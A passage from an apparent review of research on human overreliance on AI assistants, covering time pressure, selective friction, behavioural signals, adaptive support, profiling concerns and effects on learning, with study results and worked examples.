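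Zhi and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's first replies anchored people. Most people with early access mainly asked it for summaries or clarification, not to write the essay or make the decision. Someone who reads a summary may assume it covers the points that matter and not go back to the documents to look for others. People with continuous access opened 2.4 documents on average while writing, compared with 3.6 for people with no chatbot.

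When people had 30 minutes, those with late access made about as many arguments as those with no access, but their essays were significantly less one-sided. One participant had written an essay against the company's offer, then asked the chatbot whether the city should accept it. The chatbot listed points on both sides, and the participant added some of those in favour. The chatbot challenged the participant's perspective without opposing it, because the participant already had a position to compare the answer with.

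Zhi and colleagues also cite a creative writing experiment by Qin and colleagues, in which people's ideas were less original when they used a language model throughout than when they used it only in the second half.

These results are limited evidence about overreliance. The council's decision had no right answer, the researchers found no errors in the chatbot's accounts of the documents during testing, and a high score mostly reflected the number of arguments rather than their quality. Participants also had to stay until the time ran out, so nobody could benefit from finishing early. In a pilot without a time limit, people took about 20 minutes, which is between the two conditions' limits, so it is unclear which order would be better for someone who takes that long.

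Still, it seems reasonable to decide when to consult a chatbot based on how much time is available. A boiler owner whose heating has just failed in January should probably ask it straight away, but one who has a month to decide may do better to read the quotes first.

### Deciding against the clock

Time limits might do harm by strengthening anchoring. People adjust away from an anchor step by step, so a deadline can stop them early and leave them closer to it.

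Rastogi and colleagues tested the effect of time limits on 47 people who predicted whether students would pass a course. Each case lasted 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, with an AI prediction on the screen from the start. In 8 of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct prediction, which produced errors that people had a fair chance of spotting. Participants rejected these wrong predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% with 25 seconds. In the other 28 cases, where the AI was right about three-quarters of the time, they rejected about 10% of its predictions whatever the limit.

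The extra time seems to have helped people tell errors from correct answers, since they rejected more of the planted errors without becoming more sceptical overall. But participants could not move on until the time was up, so a longer limit also meant a longer wait. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from relaxing a tight deadline and how much came from making people stay with each case.

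A second experiment, with 479 people, suggests that extra time alone is not enough. The researchers gave one group 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Another group got the same times and was also told whether the AI's confidence was low or high. The table shows accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong.

| | Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|
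| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, about 18 seconds for every case | 36.4% |
| AI, 25 seconds for these cases | 37.5% |
| AI, 25 seconds for these cases and a "low confidence" label | 43.8% |

Giving people seven more seconds made almost no difference unless a label told them why they had the extra time. No group got the label without the extra time, so the label alone may account for the whole improvement. People given both still did far worse than those who never saw the AI's prediction. Accuracy over all cases was about 61% to 62% in every group, including the one without AI.

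The effect of a countdown depends on when the AI's advice arrives. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 people spent 20 minutes solving logic puzzles, each of which involved following a set of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half the participants saw a clock for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. The countdown turned red at zero, but running over carried no penalty.

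| | Overreliance, no timer → timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer → timer | Accuracy, no timer → timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice first | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% |
| User decides first | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% |
| No AI | – | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% |

Overreliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when the medicine it suggested was wrong or inferior. The timer raised overreliance significantly when the advice was on screen from the start, and by less when people had to decide first. Overreliance differed significantly between the two orders only with the timer, so asking users to decide first may be most useful when they are in a hurry.

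The accuracy column shows only a three-point drop with the timer when AI advice came first, because the AI was usually right. People also worked almost twice as fast. At the average speeds, they would solve about 22 puzzles correctly in 20 minutes with the timer and about 12 without it. If the puzzles matter equally and errors do little harm, the timer is worth using despite the overreliance, but it would not be in an emergency room, where a wrong prescription can kill someone.

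In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off every five minutes. The timer did not significantly increase overreliance on advice shown first, apparently because people who had worked against the clock kept up the pace after it disappeared.

The larger experiment also found a possible drawback of restricting access. When there was no timer, people who received AI advice before their decision on only some of the puzzles overrelied on it more than people who received it before every decision. Advice may seem more valuable when it is scarce. If this also applies to chatbots, an access window could make users less critical while it is open.

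A deadline can also reduce reliance on AI. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied the time people had to give a first answer and the time they had to revise it after seeing the AI's suggestion. Less time for the first answer had no consistent effect, but people with less time to revise usually followed the AI less and generally stuck to their initial answers.

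This fits the anchoring account if the anchor is whatever answer the person already has. A deadline makes people more likely to keep the AI's answer if they see it first, and more likely to keep their own if they decide first and then have limited time to revise, but it doesn't help them work out which answer is right.

Time pressure doesn't always increase reliance on AI, as Cao and colleagues' result shows, but some researchers treat the effect as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a new measure of reliance and tests it by giving people one hour or four hours to build a web application, on the assumption that a valid measure should be higher with one hour. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, provides some support for this assumption. Time pressure increased the weight of advice from 0.48 to 0.54, though this measure doesn't distinguish good advice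 from bad.

### Cognitive surrender, deadlines and rewards

These experiments all showed users a recommendation, whereas people using a chatbot can choose whether to ask. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what people do with the chatbot's reply. They distinguish cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer uncritically, from handing over one step and continuing to reason about the rest.

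Their three experiments used seven questions from a test of cognitive reflection, each with an obvious wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and give the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short, confident explanation each time.

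In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People who could use one got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions, and then followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77% against 65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

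People with the chatbot still averaged about 51% accuracy, compared with 46% for people without it. On these figures, a chatbot would improve people's results if it was right more than about 36% of the time. Surrendering to the chatbot can be reasonable for someone who would otherwise often fall for the obvious answer, which is one reason it may be hard to discourage.

The second experiment added a deadline for some of its 485 participants. They had 30 seconds for each question, including any time spent consulting the chatbot, and a late answer counted as wrong. The third experiment had no deadline, but some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. The table covers only the questions on which people consulted the chatbot.

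| | Followed correct answers | Followed wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, no deadline | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

With the deadline, people followed wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones. The change in discrimination between correct and wrong answers was not significant (p = 0.10), and part of it may come from the study's design. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that come to mind first, so someone who ran out of time to read the reply and answered intuitively would appear to have followed bad advice. There is no sign that the deadline made people more selective.

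The 30-second deadline also did not make people use the chatbot more. They consulted it on 50% of the questions with the deadline and 54% without. Typing a question and reading the reply takes up much of the 30 seconds, whereas the advice in the alien puzzles was already on the screen. A tight limit might therefore reduce chatbot use simply by leaving too little time to consult it.

Shaw and Nave conclude that an accurate chatbot "buffered" the harm from time pressure. When the chatbot was right, frequent users were more accurate under the deadline (71%) than people who rarely used it (34%). But people chose how often to use it, so other differences between the groups could contribute to the gap. In the pooled analysis of all three experiments, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both on questions without a chatbot and on questions with an accurate one. The accurate chatbot helped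 people answer more questions correctly, but it doesn't seem to have reduced the harm from the deadline.

Unlike the deadline, rewards and feedback made people better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. People followed more of the correct answers and rejected more than twice as many of the wrong ones, so discrimination rose by 27 points. Cognitive forcing raised it by an estimated 11 points in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, though the tasks were very different. The 27-point gain suggests that many people can check an answer when they have a reason to, as Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of checking predicts.

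The experiment combined money with feedback, so it isn't clear which was responsible. An ordinary chatbot can't easily offer either. It would need the correct answer in advance to tell users whether they were right to accept the one it gave. Even with both money and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot followed most of its wrong answers.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to defer to it. People with a higher need for cognition or better scores on a short intelligence test did better when the chatbot was wrong.

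### Where a deadline might still help

None of these experiments tested a chatbot that itself limits how long the user has to reply. Shaw and Nave's deadline comes closest, but it covered the whole question, whereas a boiler owner with 60 seconds to accept or reject a recommendation has all of their checking time after the answer. That is too short to phone an installer. Results from the alien puzzles suggest that the limit would make an owner with no view yet more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that an owner who had already decided on a repair would stick with it.

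A time limit is therefore an odd choice for designers who want users to reflect, because it takes away the time for thought that the other frictions are meant to create. Sabouri and colleagues cite a 2024 study that used the same kind of reflection test as Shaw and Nave. According to the study's title, time delay boosts deliberation and time pressure hinders it.

A time limit makes more sense when reflection isn't the aim. Someone sorting hundreds of routine messages with an accurate assistant may lose more by dwelling on each suggestion than by accepting an occasional mistake. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025) reviews evidence that time pressure can also improve focus, but that too much of it causes anxiety, heavier workload and more errors. It describes a system that learns to adjust the time pressure while people answer arithmetic questions. This may be better than a fixed countdown, although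 doing arithmetic faster is a different skill from spotting mistakes in someone else's answer.

Designers who want people to check an answer could set a minimum time instead of a maximum, for example by keeping the "accept" button inactive for 20 seconds. In experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, participants rejected more wrong predictions when they had to wait longer before moving on. The second experiment suggests that users would also need a reason to look again, such as a warning that the assistant is unsure.

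### Break reminders

Break reminders and session caps are meant to limit how long people use an assistant. A person can accept a wrong answer in the first minute, before any reminder appears, or work carefully for two hours. Because a reminder could reduce use without changing how people judge answers, researchers should evaluate it on outcomes such as total time, sleep or dependence.

A strict time limit could act as a deadline as it approaches, so a user with three minutes left may accept an answer they would otherwise have checked. Zhi and colleagues suggest using session timers differently, to adjust the help to the time available. The assistant would help immediately when people have little time and encourage them to work alone first when they have plenty.

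## Choosing when to add friction and for whom

Suppose the boiler owner asks the assistant a dozen questions in an afternoon, including what the pressure gauge should read, how to word an email to the installer and, last, whether to spend £3,000 on a new boiler. Making the owner question the last answer could save them a lot of money, but doing so for all twelve would mostly waste their time, and they might stop reading the prompts before reaching the one that matters.

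Selective friction adds a step only when some condition, the trigger, applies. The trigger can depend on the request, the answer or the user.

| Trigger | When the boiler owner would meet friction | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | On any question about gas safety | It misses errors on topics that seem harmless |
| The model's uncertainty | When the estimate of fuel savings has a low confidence score | The model can be confident and wrong |
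| Stakes | Before the assistant places a £3,000 order | It interrupts right and wrong answers alike |
| The user's behaviour | When the owner pastes an answer into an email within seconds | The owner may have good reason to trust that answer |

Uncertainty seems the most direct trigger for friction, since it targets the answers most likely to be wrong. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that reliable uncertainty estimates are harder to compute for language models than for older systems that predicted a single label.

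Designers also have to decide what to show when friction is triggered. Rastogi and colleagues' results suggest that a pause should come with a reason, such as a "low confidence" label.

### What selective friction could save

The savings depend mostly on how well the trigger finds errors. Consider 1,000 answers under these invented but plausible assumptions:

- 50 of the answers (5%) are wrong.
- Each prompt takes the user 20 seconds.
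- A prompt lowers the acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 40%, and of right answers from 90% to 85%.
- A user who rejects an answer solves the problem alone half the time.
- The trigger flags 100 answers and catches 60% of the errors, so 30 of the flagged answers are wrong and 70 are right.

| | Friction on all 1,000 | Friction on the flagged 100 | Friction on a random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
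| Accepted errors prevented | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Extra right answers rejected | 48 | 4 | 5 |
| Time spent on prompts | 5 h 33 min | 33 min | 33 min |
| Time per prevented error | 33 min | 6 min | 33 min |
| Change in correct decisions | −19 | +1 | −2 |

Friction on every answer prevents the most errors, but users reject so many right answers that they make 19 fewer correct decisions overall. Friction on only the flagged tenth of answers prevents more than half as many errors in a tenth of the time. The last column shows that this advantage comes from finding errors rather than from prompting less often, since a trigger no better than chance takes as much time per prevented error as prompting on every answer.

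Prompting on everything still prevents four more errors than prompting only on flagged cases, but it takes five more hours, or 75 minutes for each additional error prevented. That may be worth it for drug doses but not for recipes.

A missed error can also do more harm than it would without friction, because users may assume that an answer without a prompt is safe. In this example, the trigger misses 20 wrong answers. If users accepted 90% of those instead of 60%, they would accept six more errors, which would cancel the benefit of the prompts.

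The stakes can enter the calculation directly, by the same reasoning that applies to clarifying questions. A prompt is worthwhile if

*q* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *e* × *L* + *c*

where *q* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* and *e* are the drops in acceptance of wrong and right answers, *H* is the harm from an accepted error, *L* is the loss from rejecting a right answer, and *c* is the value of the user's time. Suppose that rejecting a right answer loses the boiler owner £20 worth of phone calls and that 20 seconds of their time are worth 10p. On an ordinary answer, with a 5% chance of error, a prompt is worthwhile only if a mistake would lose the owner more than about £105. On a flagged answer, with a 30% chance of error, the threshold falls to about £13. A good trigger would therefore combine the chance of error with the stakes, since neither is enough alone.

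### An extra button and a reminder

Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, ran what they believe was the first test of selective friction with a language model. They asked 100 people online to answer multiple-choice questions on US foreign policy, elementary mathematics, and high-school computer science and biology. Participants first answered five questions per topic without help, then ten more per topic with a button they could press to highlight the model's answer. After each question in the second set, they learned whether they had been right and, if they had looked at the model's answer, whether it had been right.

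Forty-seven people could see the model's prediction with one click. The other 53 had to click a second button on any topic where they had scored higher than the model in the quiz. Their first click brought up a message asking whether they really wanted to see the prediction. The message gave the model's average score out of ten on that topic and an estimate of the user's own score.

The model was an early version of GPT-3.5, and the researchers made it less accurate on foreign policy and computer science so that its performance would vary by topic.

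| | Model's accuracy | People who met friction (of 53) | Users' accuracy, no friction → friction group | Users' estimate of the model's accuracy, no friction → friction group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy | 30% | 42 | 40% → 46% | 53% → 45% |
| Mathematics | 30% | 49 | 67% → 66% | 63% → 57% |
| Computer science | 60% | 12 | 55% → 58% | 58% → 53% |
| Biology | 90% | 0 | 67% → 67% | 60% → 55% |

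On all four topics, people in the friction group asked for the model's answer significantly less often, with no significant change in accuracy. They spent four or five seconds longer per question on foreign policy and mathematics, though the time spent generally did not differ significantly between the groups.

Requests also fell in biology, where nobody met any friction. Collins and colleagues call this spillover and suggest that people who read that the model was poor at mathematics may have assumed it was poor at everything, or that reminders of their own ability may have made them more confident in general. The ratings fit both explanations, since the friction group rated the model lower and themselves higher on every topic, by 8 to 12 points. But these averages are imprecise enough that the differences could be due to chance.

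If the lower estimates are real, they were an improvement for foreign policy and mathematics, where people greatly overestimated the model. On biology, people already underestimated it by 30 points, and the friction group underestimated it by 35. The model was right 90% of the time and the users 67%, so they should have been asking it more often. Their accuracy on biology did not fall, but a designer can't assume that friction on one topic won't affect the others.

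According to the abstract, friction reduces overreliance by lowering click rates, but requesting an answer isn't the same as accepting a wrong one. Some participants clicked to confirm an answer they had already chosen, and others were curious; one wrote, "I had to look." The researchers recorded only final answers, so they couldn't tell how often people switched to a wrong answer after seeing it. The message also combined an extra click with useful information about who was more likely to be right. One participant called the information "a major factor", and a plain notice with no second button might have worked just as well.

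The trigger was rough because five questions are too few to measure someone's ability. On computer science, a user had to get at least four of the five right to beat the model's 60%. Someone whose true accuracy was 50% would do this by luck 19% of the time, and would then be wrongly told that they were better than the model. Someone whose true accuracy was 70% would miss that threshold 47% of the time and see no message.

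Current models would do far better on questions like these, so a trigger that requires the user to beat the model would rarely go off. It would make more sense when the user knows something the model doesn't, such as how their boiler has behaved over the past twelve years.

### Mouse and keyboard signals

A quiz interrupts people before they start. A less intrusive approach is to infer from how people work whether they are checking the answers. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, published in 2026, looked for such signals in 77 people recruited from two universities. Each did three kinds of task with a chatbot based on GPT-4, in sessions of 15 minutes:

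- ranking items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, where the chatbot gave a wrong ranking;
- summarising a 700-word article about sneezing, where it altered 11 facts;
- planning a trip to Copenhagen, where it included 20 errors, such as wrong admission prices.

The chatbot had instructions to defend the planted errors if anyone questioned them. For the article and the trip, overreliance was the share of those errors that remained in the participant's final text. For the ranking, it was how much worse participants did with the chatbot than without it.

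A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers cut these logs into overlapping segments of 10 to 60 seconds, and an algorithm grouped similar segments into 154 clusters. Of the 54 that passed consistency tests, 18 came from people with significantly higher or lower overreliance than the rest. The researchers sorted the behaviour into five patterns.

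| | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting (trip) | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Start of the task (article and trip) | No distinctive pattern | Scrolling through the task itself, with pauses |
| Consulting the chatbot (ranking) | Switching back to it for each item | Reading its answer once, then ranking alone |
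| Editing (article) | Fast scrolling, then one long copy or paste | Small changes at specific places |
| Hesitation (ranking) | A long pause, then a follow-up question | No distinctive pattern |

Hesitation is the surprising one, because pausing to ask a follow-up question looks like careful checking. One participant who disagreed with the ranking discussed it with the chatbot and said "it convinced me". The chatbot had been instructed to defend its errors, which makes follow-up questions look worse than they would with one that admits mistakes, so this pattern may not apply to ordinary assistants. But it shows that doubt isn't much protection if people try to resolve it by asking the source of the error.

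The link between pasting and overreliance is partly built into the measure, since someone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes any errors in it. Treating these patterns as signs of overreliance in ordinary use would also be risky. Every participant worked with a chatbot that was wrong, so the study can't distinguish people who accept wrong answers from people who accept most answers. Someone who pastes a correct email without editing it would trigger the same friction as someone who pastes a faulty one.

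The researchers propose an intervention for each pattern. When someone pastes repeatedly, the assistant could highlight the names and numbers in the pasted text and look for sources that confirm them. When someone sends a prompt almost at once, it could first show a short statement of the task's goals for them to confirm or edit. The researchers tested none of these interventions, and say they had too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. The paper also doesn't report how many overreliant users each pattern would catch or how many careful users it would interrupt, which are the two figures a designer would need most.

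Most of the patterns came from a single task, and the hesitation pattern came from only nine people. The researchers acknowledge that time pressure, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same behaviour. For now, these signals could reasonably trigger a cue that takes no effort to ignore, such as a highlighted price, but not a step that stops the user from continuing.

### Learning which support to give

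Designers can have an algorithm learn the trigger from data instead of writing it by hand. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Participants read about a fictional person's health and goals, then chose the better of two sets of exercises. On each question, the system could offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

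In a first study, 142 people received these kinds of help largely at random. The algorithm estimated which kind led to the most correct answers in each of 64 situations. Each situation was a combination of the question's subject, whether the AI was right, how well the user had done so far, and whether they were high or low in need for cognition. The resulting policy mostly gave a recommendation when the AI was right and withheld it when the AI was wrong.

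In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, users were significantly more accurate with this policy than when they always received a recommendation and an explanation. In the first, people high in need for cognition reached 75% accuracy, compared with 71% for the AI alone. In the second, people low in need for cognition reached 77%, compared with 73% for the AI. The second experiment also tested a policy that chose the kind of help at random. It did worse, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain.

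These results greatly overstate what a real system could do, because the policy's inputs included whether the AI's recommendation was right. With only two options to choose from, a system with that information could always recommend the right one. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic and say it kept the experiment simple. A real policy would have to rely on an uncertainty score, so it would sometimes withhold good advice and give bad advice.

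People react differently to the same design depending on their need for cognition. In the first study, when advice was behind a button, people low in need for cognition opened it 21% of the time and people high in it 52%, so for the first group the design was close to having no AI. In the largest experiment, people low in need for cognition overrelied significantly more when they got an explanation without a recommendation than when they got both. Working out the answer themselves should have made them think, but they may have thought about a misleading explanation and found it plausible.

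Other systems start with no information about the user. Modiste, introduced in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, tries different kinds of support and learns which suits each person as they work. Collins and colleagues built their experiment on its interface. An assistant could also adapt to the user's current level of trust. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), arguments against the AI's answer reduced overreliance when trust was high, and arguments for it reduced underreliance when trust was low. Slowing people down helped only with overreliance. An adaptive assistant may therefore sometimes need to encourage users to accept its answer, which friction alone is unlikely to do.

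### Finding the people who overrely

Swaroop and colleagues' study using alien puzzles suggests a simpler way to adapt, based on early behaviour. They split participants into an overreliant half and a less reliant half. People's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted which half they would be in for the last ten, while personality questionnaires predicted this only weakly.

The two halves also seemed to need different treatment. Among people under time pressure who received a mixture of designs, the overreliant half got 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to decide first. The less reliant half did about equally well either way, and were faster on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first. On easy puzzles, deciding first only slowed the overreliant half down. Friction therefore seemed most promising for overreliant people with hard problems. The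 researchers found this by exploring their data afterwards, so it needed a separate test.

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*. To avoid waiting ten minutes, they used probe questions, which were puzzles with a known answer on which the AI deliberately gave wrong advice. Two well-chosen probes identified which half a person belonged to with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They expected easy puzzles to make the best probes, because only an overreliant person would follow bad advice on a puzzle they could easily solve.

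In a second study, the assistant adapted to each person after two probes. For example, it could withhold recommendations from overreliant people when the AI was uncertain, but still show them to people likely to check them. Adapting in this way made the overreliant half of participants more accurate than the comparison designs did. The less reliant half did about equally well with every design, so they had little to gain from added friction.

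Probes would be difficult to use in an ordinary chatbot, because the assistant would have to give some users an answer its designers knew to be wrong, and a boiler owner might act on it before anyone corrected it. They fit better in a training session, such as one for hospital staff learning a new diagnostic tool, where nobody treats a patient based on the answer. One session may not be enough, because Swaroop and colleagues expect a person's tendency to overrely to change with the task and perhaps from day to day.

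The adaptation can also change the behaviour it responds to. In the 2025 study, people seemed to develop different strategies for using the AI depending on the help they had seen earlier. Withholding doubtful advice could make people less critical of the advice they still receive, as seemed to happen when advice was scarce in the alien puzzles without a timer.

### When people stop reading the prompts

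People tend to respond less to a prompt the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. For AI assistants, the closest evidence comes from security warnings, which computer users often click through after seeing them many times, and drug-interaction alerts, which doctors often dismiss when most have been irrelevant to their patients. Dismissing these prompts is usually the right decision, so people learn to do it without reading them. The analogy isn't exact, because a question about an AI's answer can refer to that answer, whereas a standard warning is the same each time.

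Selective friction should slow habituation because users see fewer prompts and a larger share of them are justified. In the example of 1,000 answers, 95% of the prompts concern a right answer when every answer gets one, compared with 70% when the trigger is used. A user who responds to ten flagged answers will still find nothing wrong with seven of them on average. Flagging fewer answers would usually improve this ratio but miss more errors.

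The experiments on AI assistants are too short to show how quickly the effect fades. In Collins and colleagues' study, participants could see the same message up to ten times per topic in a session of about half an hour. The published click rates are averages, so they don't show whether people responded less by the tenth time. People can also get around friction from the start, as one of Chen and Gero's participants did by padding prompts with repeated letters.

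If users start dismissing a 20-second prompt in two seconds, it will probably prevent very few errors. Designers should therefore track how often people change an answer after a prompt, and remove prompts that no longer have an effect. A quick response alone doesn't show that a user ignored the prompt, because someone who knows the subject may also respond quickly.

### The problem with profiling users

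Friction that adapts to the person can be unfair even when it works, because it treats people differently. Collins and colleagues point out that expertise may be unevenly distributed between legally protected groups. If so, some groups would have to put in more effort to get the same answer. In their design, people who did better than the model had to make the extra click. Swaroop and colleagues' design applies restrictions to people who overrely on the AI, and in the 2025 study these people were lower in need for cognition.

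This is defensible because the overreliant users were the ones who became more accurate, and giving everyone the same interface leaves that group with more errors. But the benefit depends on putting people in the right group, and a label based on a few questions will sometimes be wrong. Behavioural signals could be wrong more often for some groups than for others. Someone who uses dictation or a screen reader will scroll and type differently, and someone writing in a second language may paste more text because they trust the assistant's grammar. The 77 participants in the mouse and keyboard study came from two universities and averaged 22 years old, so their habits are a poor standard for everyone else.

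Privacy is another difficulty. Participants in that study agreed to install an extension that recorded their clicks, typing and conversations. An office assistant that collected the same data could also score how carelessly each employee accepts AI answers, and a manager might use that score in a performance review. Employees who knew this might scroll and edit just to look careful, which would make the signal useless as a trigger for friction.

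Triggers based on the topic or the stakes avoid most of these problems because they require no record of the user. The boiler owner would get the same prompt before a £3,000 order as anyone else. If a designer wants to adapt to the person, it would be safer to keep the data on the user's own device, delete it after the session, and let the user see and correct the label. Collins and colleagues partly did this by showing people the score that had triggered the message, so those who thought the score was wrong could click past it.

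## Effects on learning and on later work without the assistant

Most experiments on friction end when the task does, so they can show that an extra step made people slower or more careful during the task, but not whether it left them better able to do similar tasks later. A boiler owner who works out from a few hints why the pressure keeps dropping may be able to deal with it alone next winter, while one who is just told what to do will probably have to ask again.

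The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the term "desirable difficulty" for an obstacle that makes practice harder but improves what people can do later. Testing yourself on a chapter, for example, is harder than rereading it, but usually leads to better recall. The difficulty has to involve the thing being learned. Printing the chapter in small grey type also makes it harder to read, but does little to help people learn it. The learner also has to be able to overcome the difficulty.

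A desirable difficulty can look like a failure during practice, so practice scores are a poor way to judge it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, points out that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted output yet differ in skill, if one lets AI replace practice and the other uses it to practise more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) likewise argues that records of everyday AI use mostly show people applying skills and rarely show whether they are gaining any. The proper test is to give the same new problems to people who have used the AI and people who never had it, with no AI available to either group, and compare the results.

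### Ten minutes of easy answers

Liu and colleagues ran this test in three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so people could type "answer?" to get the answer. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right. The second experiment repeated the first with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

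| | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences were significant except for skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm, because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could pass that check by copying from the AI. In the second experiment, everyone took a short pretest before the AI appeared, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6.

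The second experiment also asked people how they had used the assistant.

| | Share of AI group | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, never had AI | – | 77% | 7% |

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the results don't establish that hints protect people. Those who ignored the assistant practised without help, just as the control group did, yet solved 12 points more of the final problems, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The same could be true of those who asked for hints. The groups did not differ significantly on the pretest, but it had only three easy problems and could easily have missed a difference. Even if hints did help, they only prevented a loss, since the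 people who used them did no better than people who had never had AI.

Ten minutes of help is also unlikely to have made anyone forget fractions. The control group had just worked through a dozen problems, and people who copied answers missed that practice. Missed practice does not explain the extra skipping as well. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. The experiments did not test either explanation, or whether the effect lasts until the next day.

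### Putting a price on help

None of those experiments added friction. The closest test of whether a small obstacle protects later ability is *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), in which 124 adults used five logical clues to put six objects in order. During the middle 20 minutes of the experiment, some participants could click a button to reveal the correct position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each click deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points. At the participants' bonus rate, even the larger deduction was worth less than three cents.

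People averaged 6.7 requests at the lower price and 3.3 at the higher one, though the evidence is weak (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test). When the button disappeared, all groups were about equally accurate, but people who had paid the lower price took 112 seconds per puzzle, significantly longer than the 87 seconds for those who had paid more and the 92 seconds for those who had never had help. A trivial charge may therefore have been enough to make people practise.

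The researchers also measured the share of their time people spent working alone before asking for help. People who spent a larger share alone improved more, and after accounting for this, the number of requests made no clear difference. This is again a correlation, but it suggests that an assistant might help more by encouraging people to try first each time than by limiting how often they can ask. The simulated AI was always right, so the experiment couldn't test whether practice helped people catch its errors.

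### Hints instead of answers

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of friction in schools on a larger scale in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. They gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students either one of two GPT-4 tutors for maths practice or only their textbook and notes. One tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while the other used teachers' input and gave hints rather than answers.

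| | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tutor | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Judging by practice grades alone, a school would have considered both tutors very successful. The guarded tutor largely removed the harm, but its users learned no more than students with a textbook, despite their large gains in practice. It also doesn't look like a typical desirable difficulty, because students did better in practice with it. The teachers' input may explain some of that improvement, but the trial can't separate its effect from the effect of withholding answers.

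Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggest that students may have lost interest once they realised the guarded tutor wouldn't give them the answers. In their own trial, with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee, they tried to give students a reason to use the hints. Half had to answer three questions in a row correctly before they could move on, so copying one answer would not be enough. Separately, half had a guarded AI tutor, while the rest used the same practice software without one.

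The three-in-a-row rule made students attempt about 4.6 more questions in the first exercise and raised the share who got three in a row by 29 percentage points, but it produced no clear gain on a test a week later. Students with the AI tutor worked more slowly but recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. Among students under the rule, those with the tutor scored about three points higher on the first topic they had practised than those without it, though the difference was only marginally significant. For the rule to improve learning, students may also have needed good help when they got stuck.

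### Trying before being told

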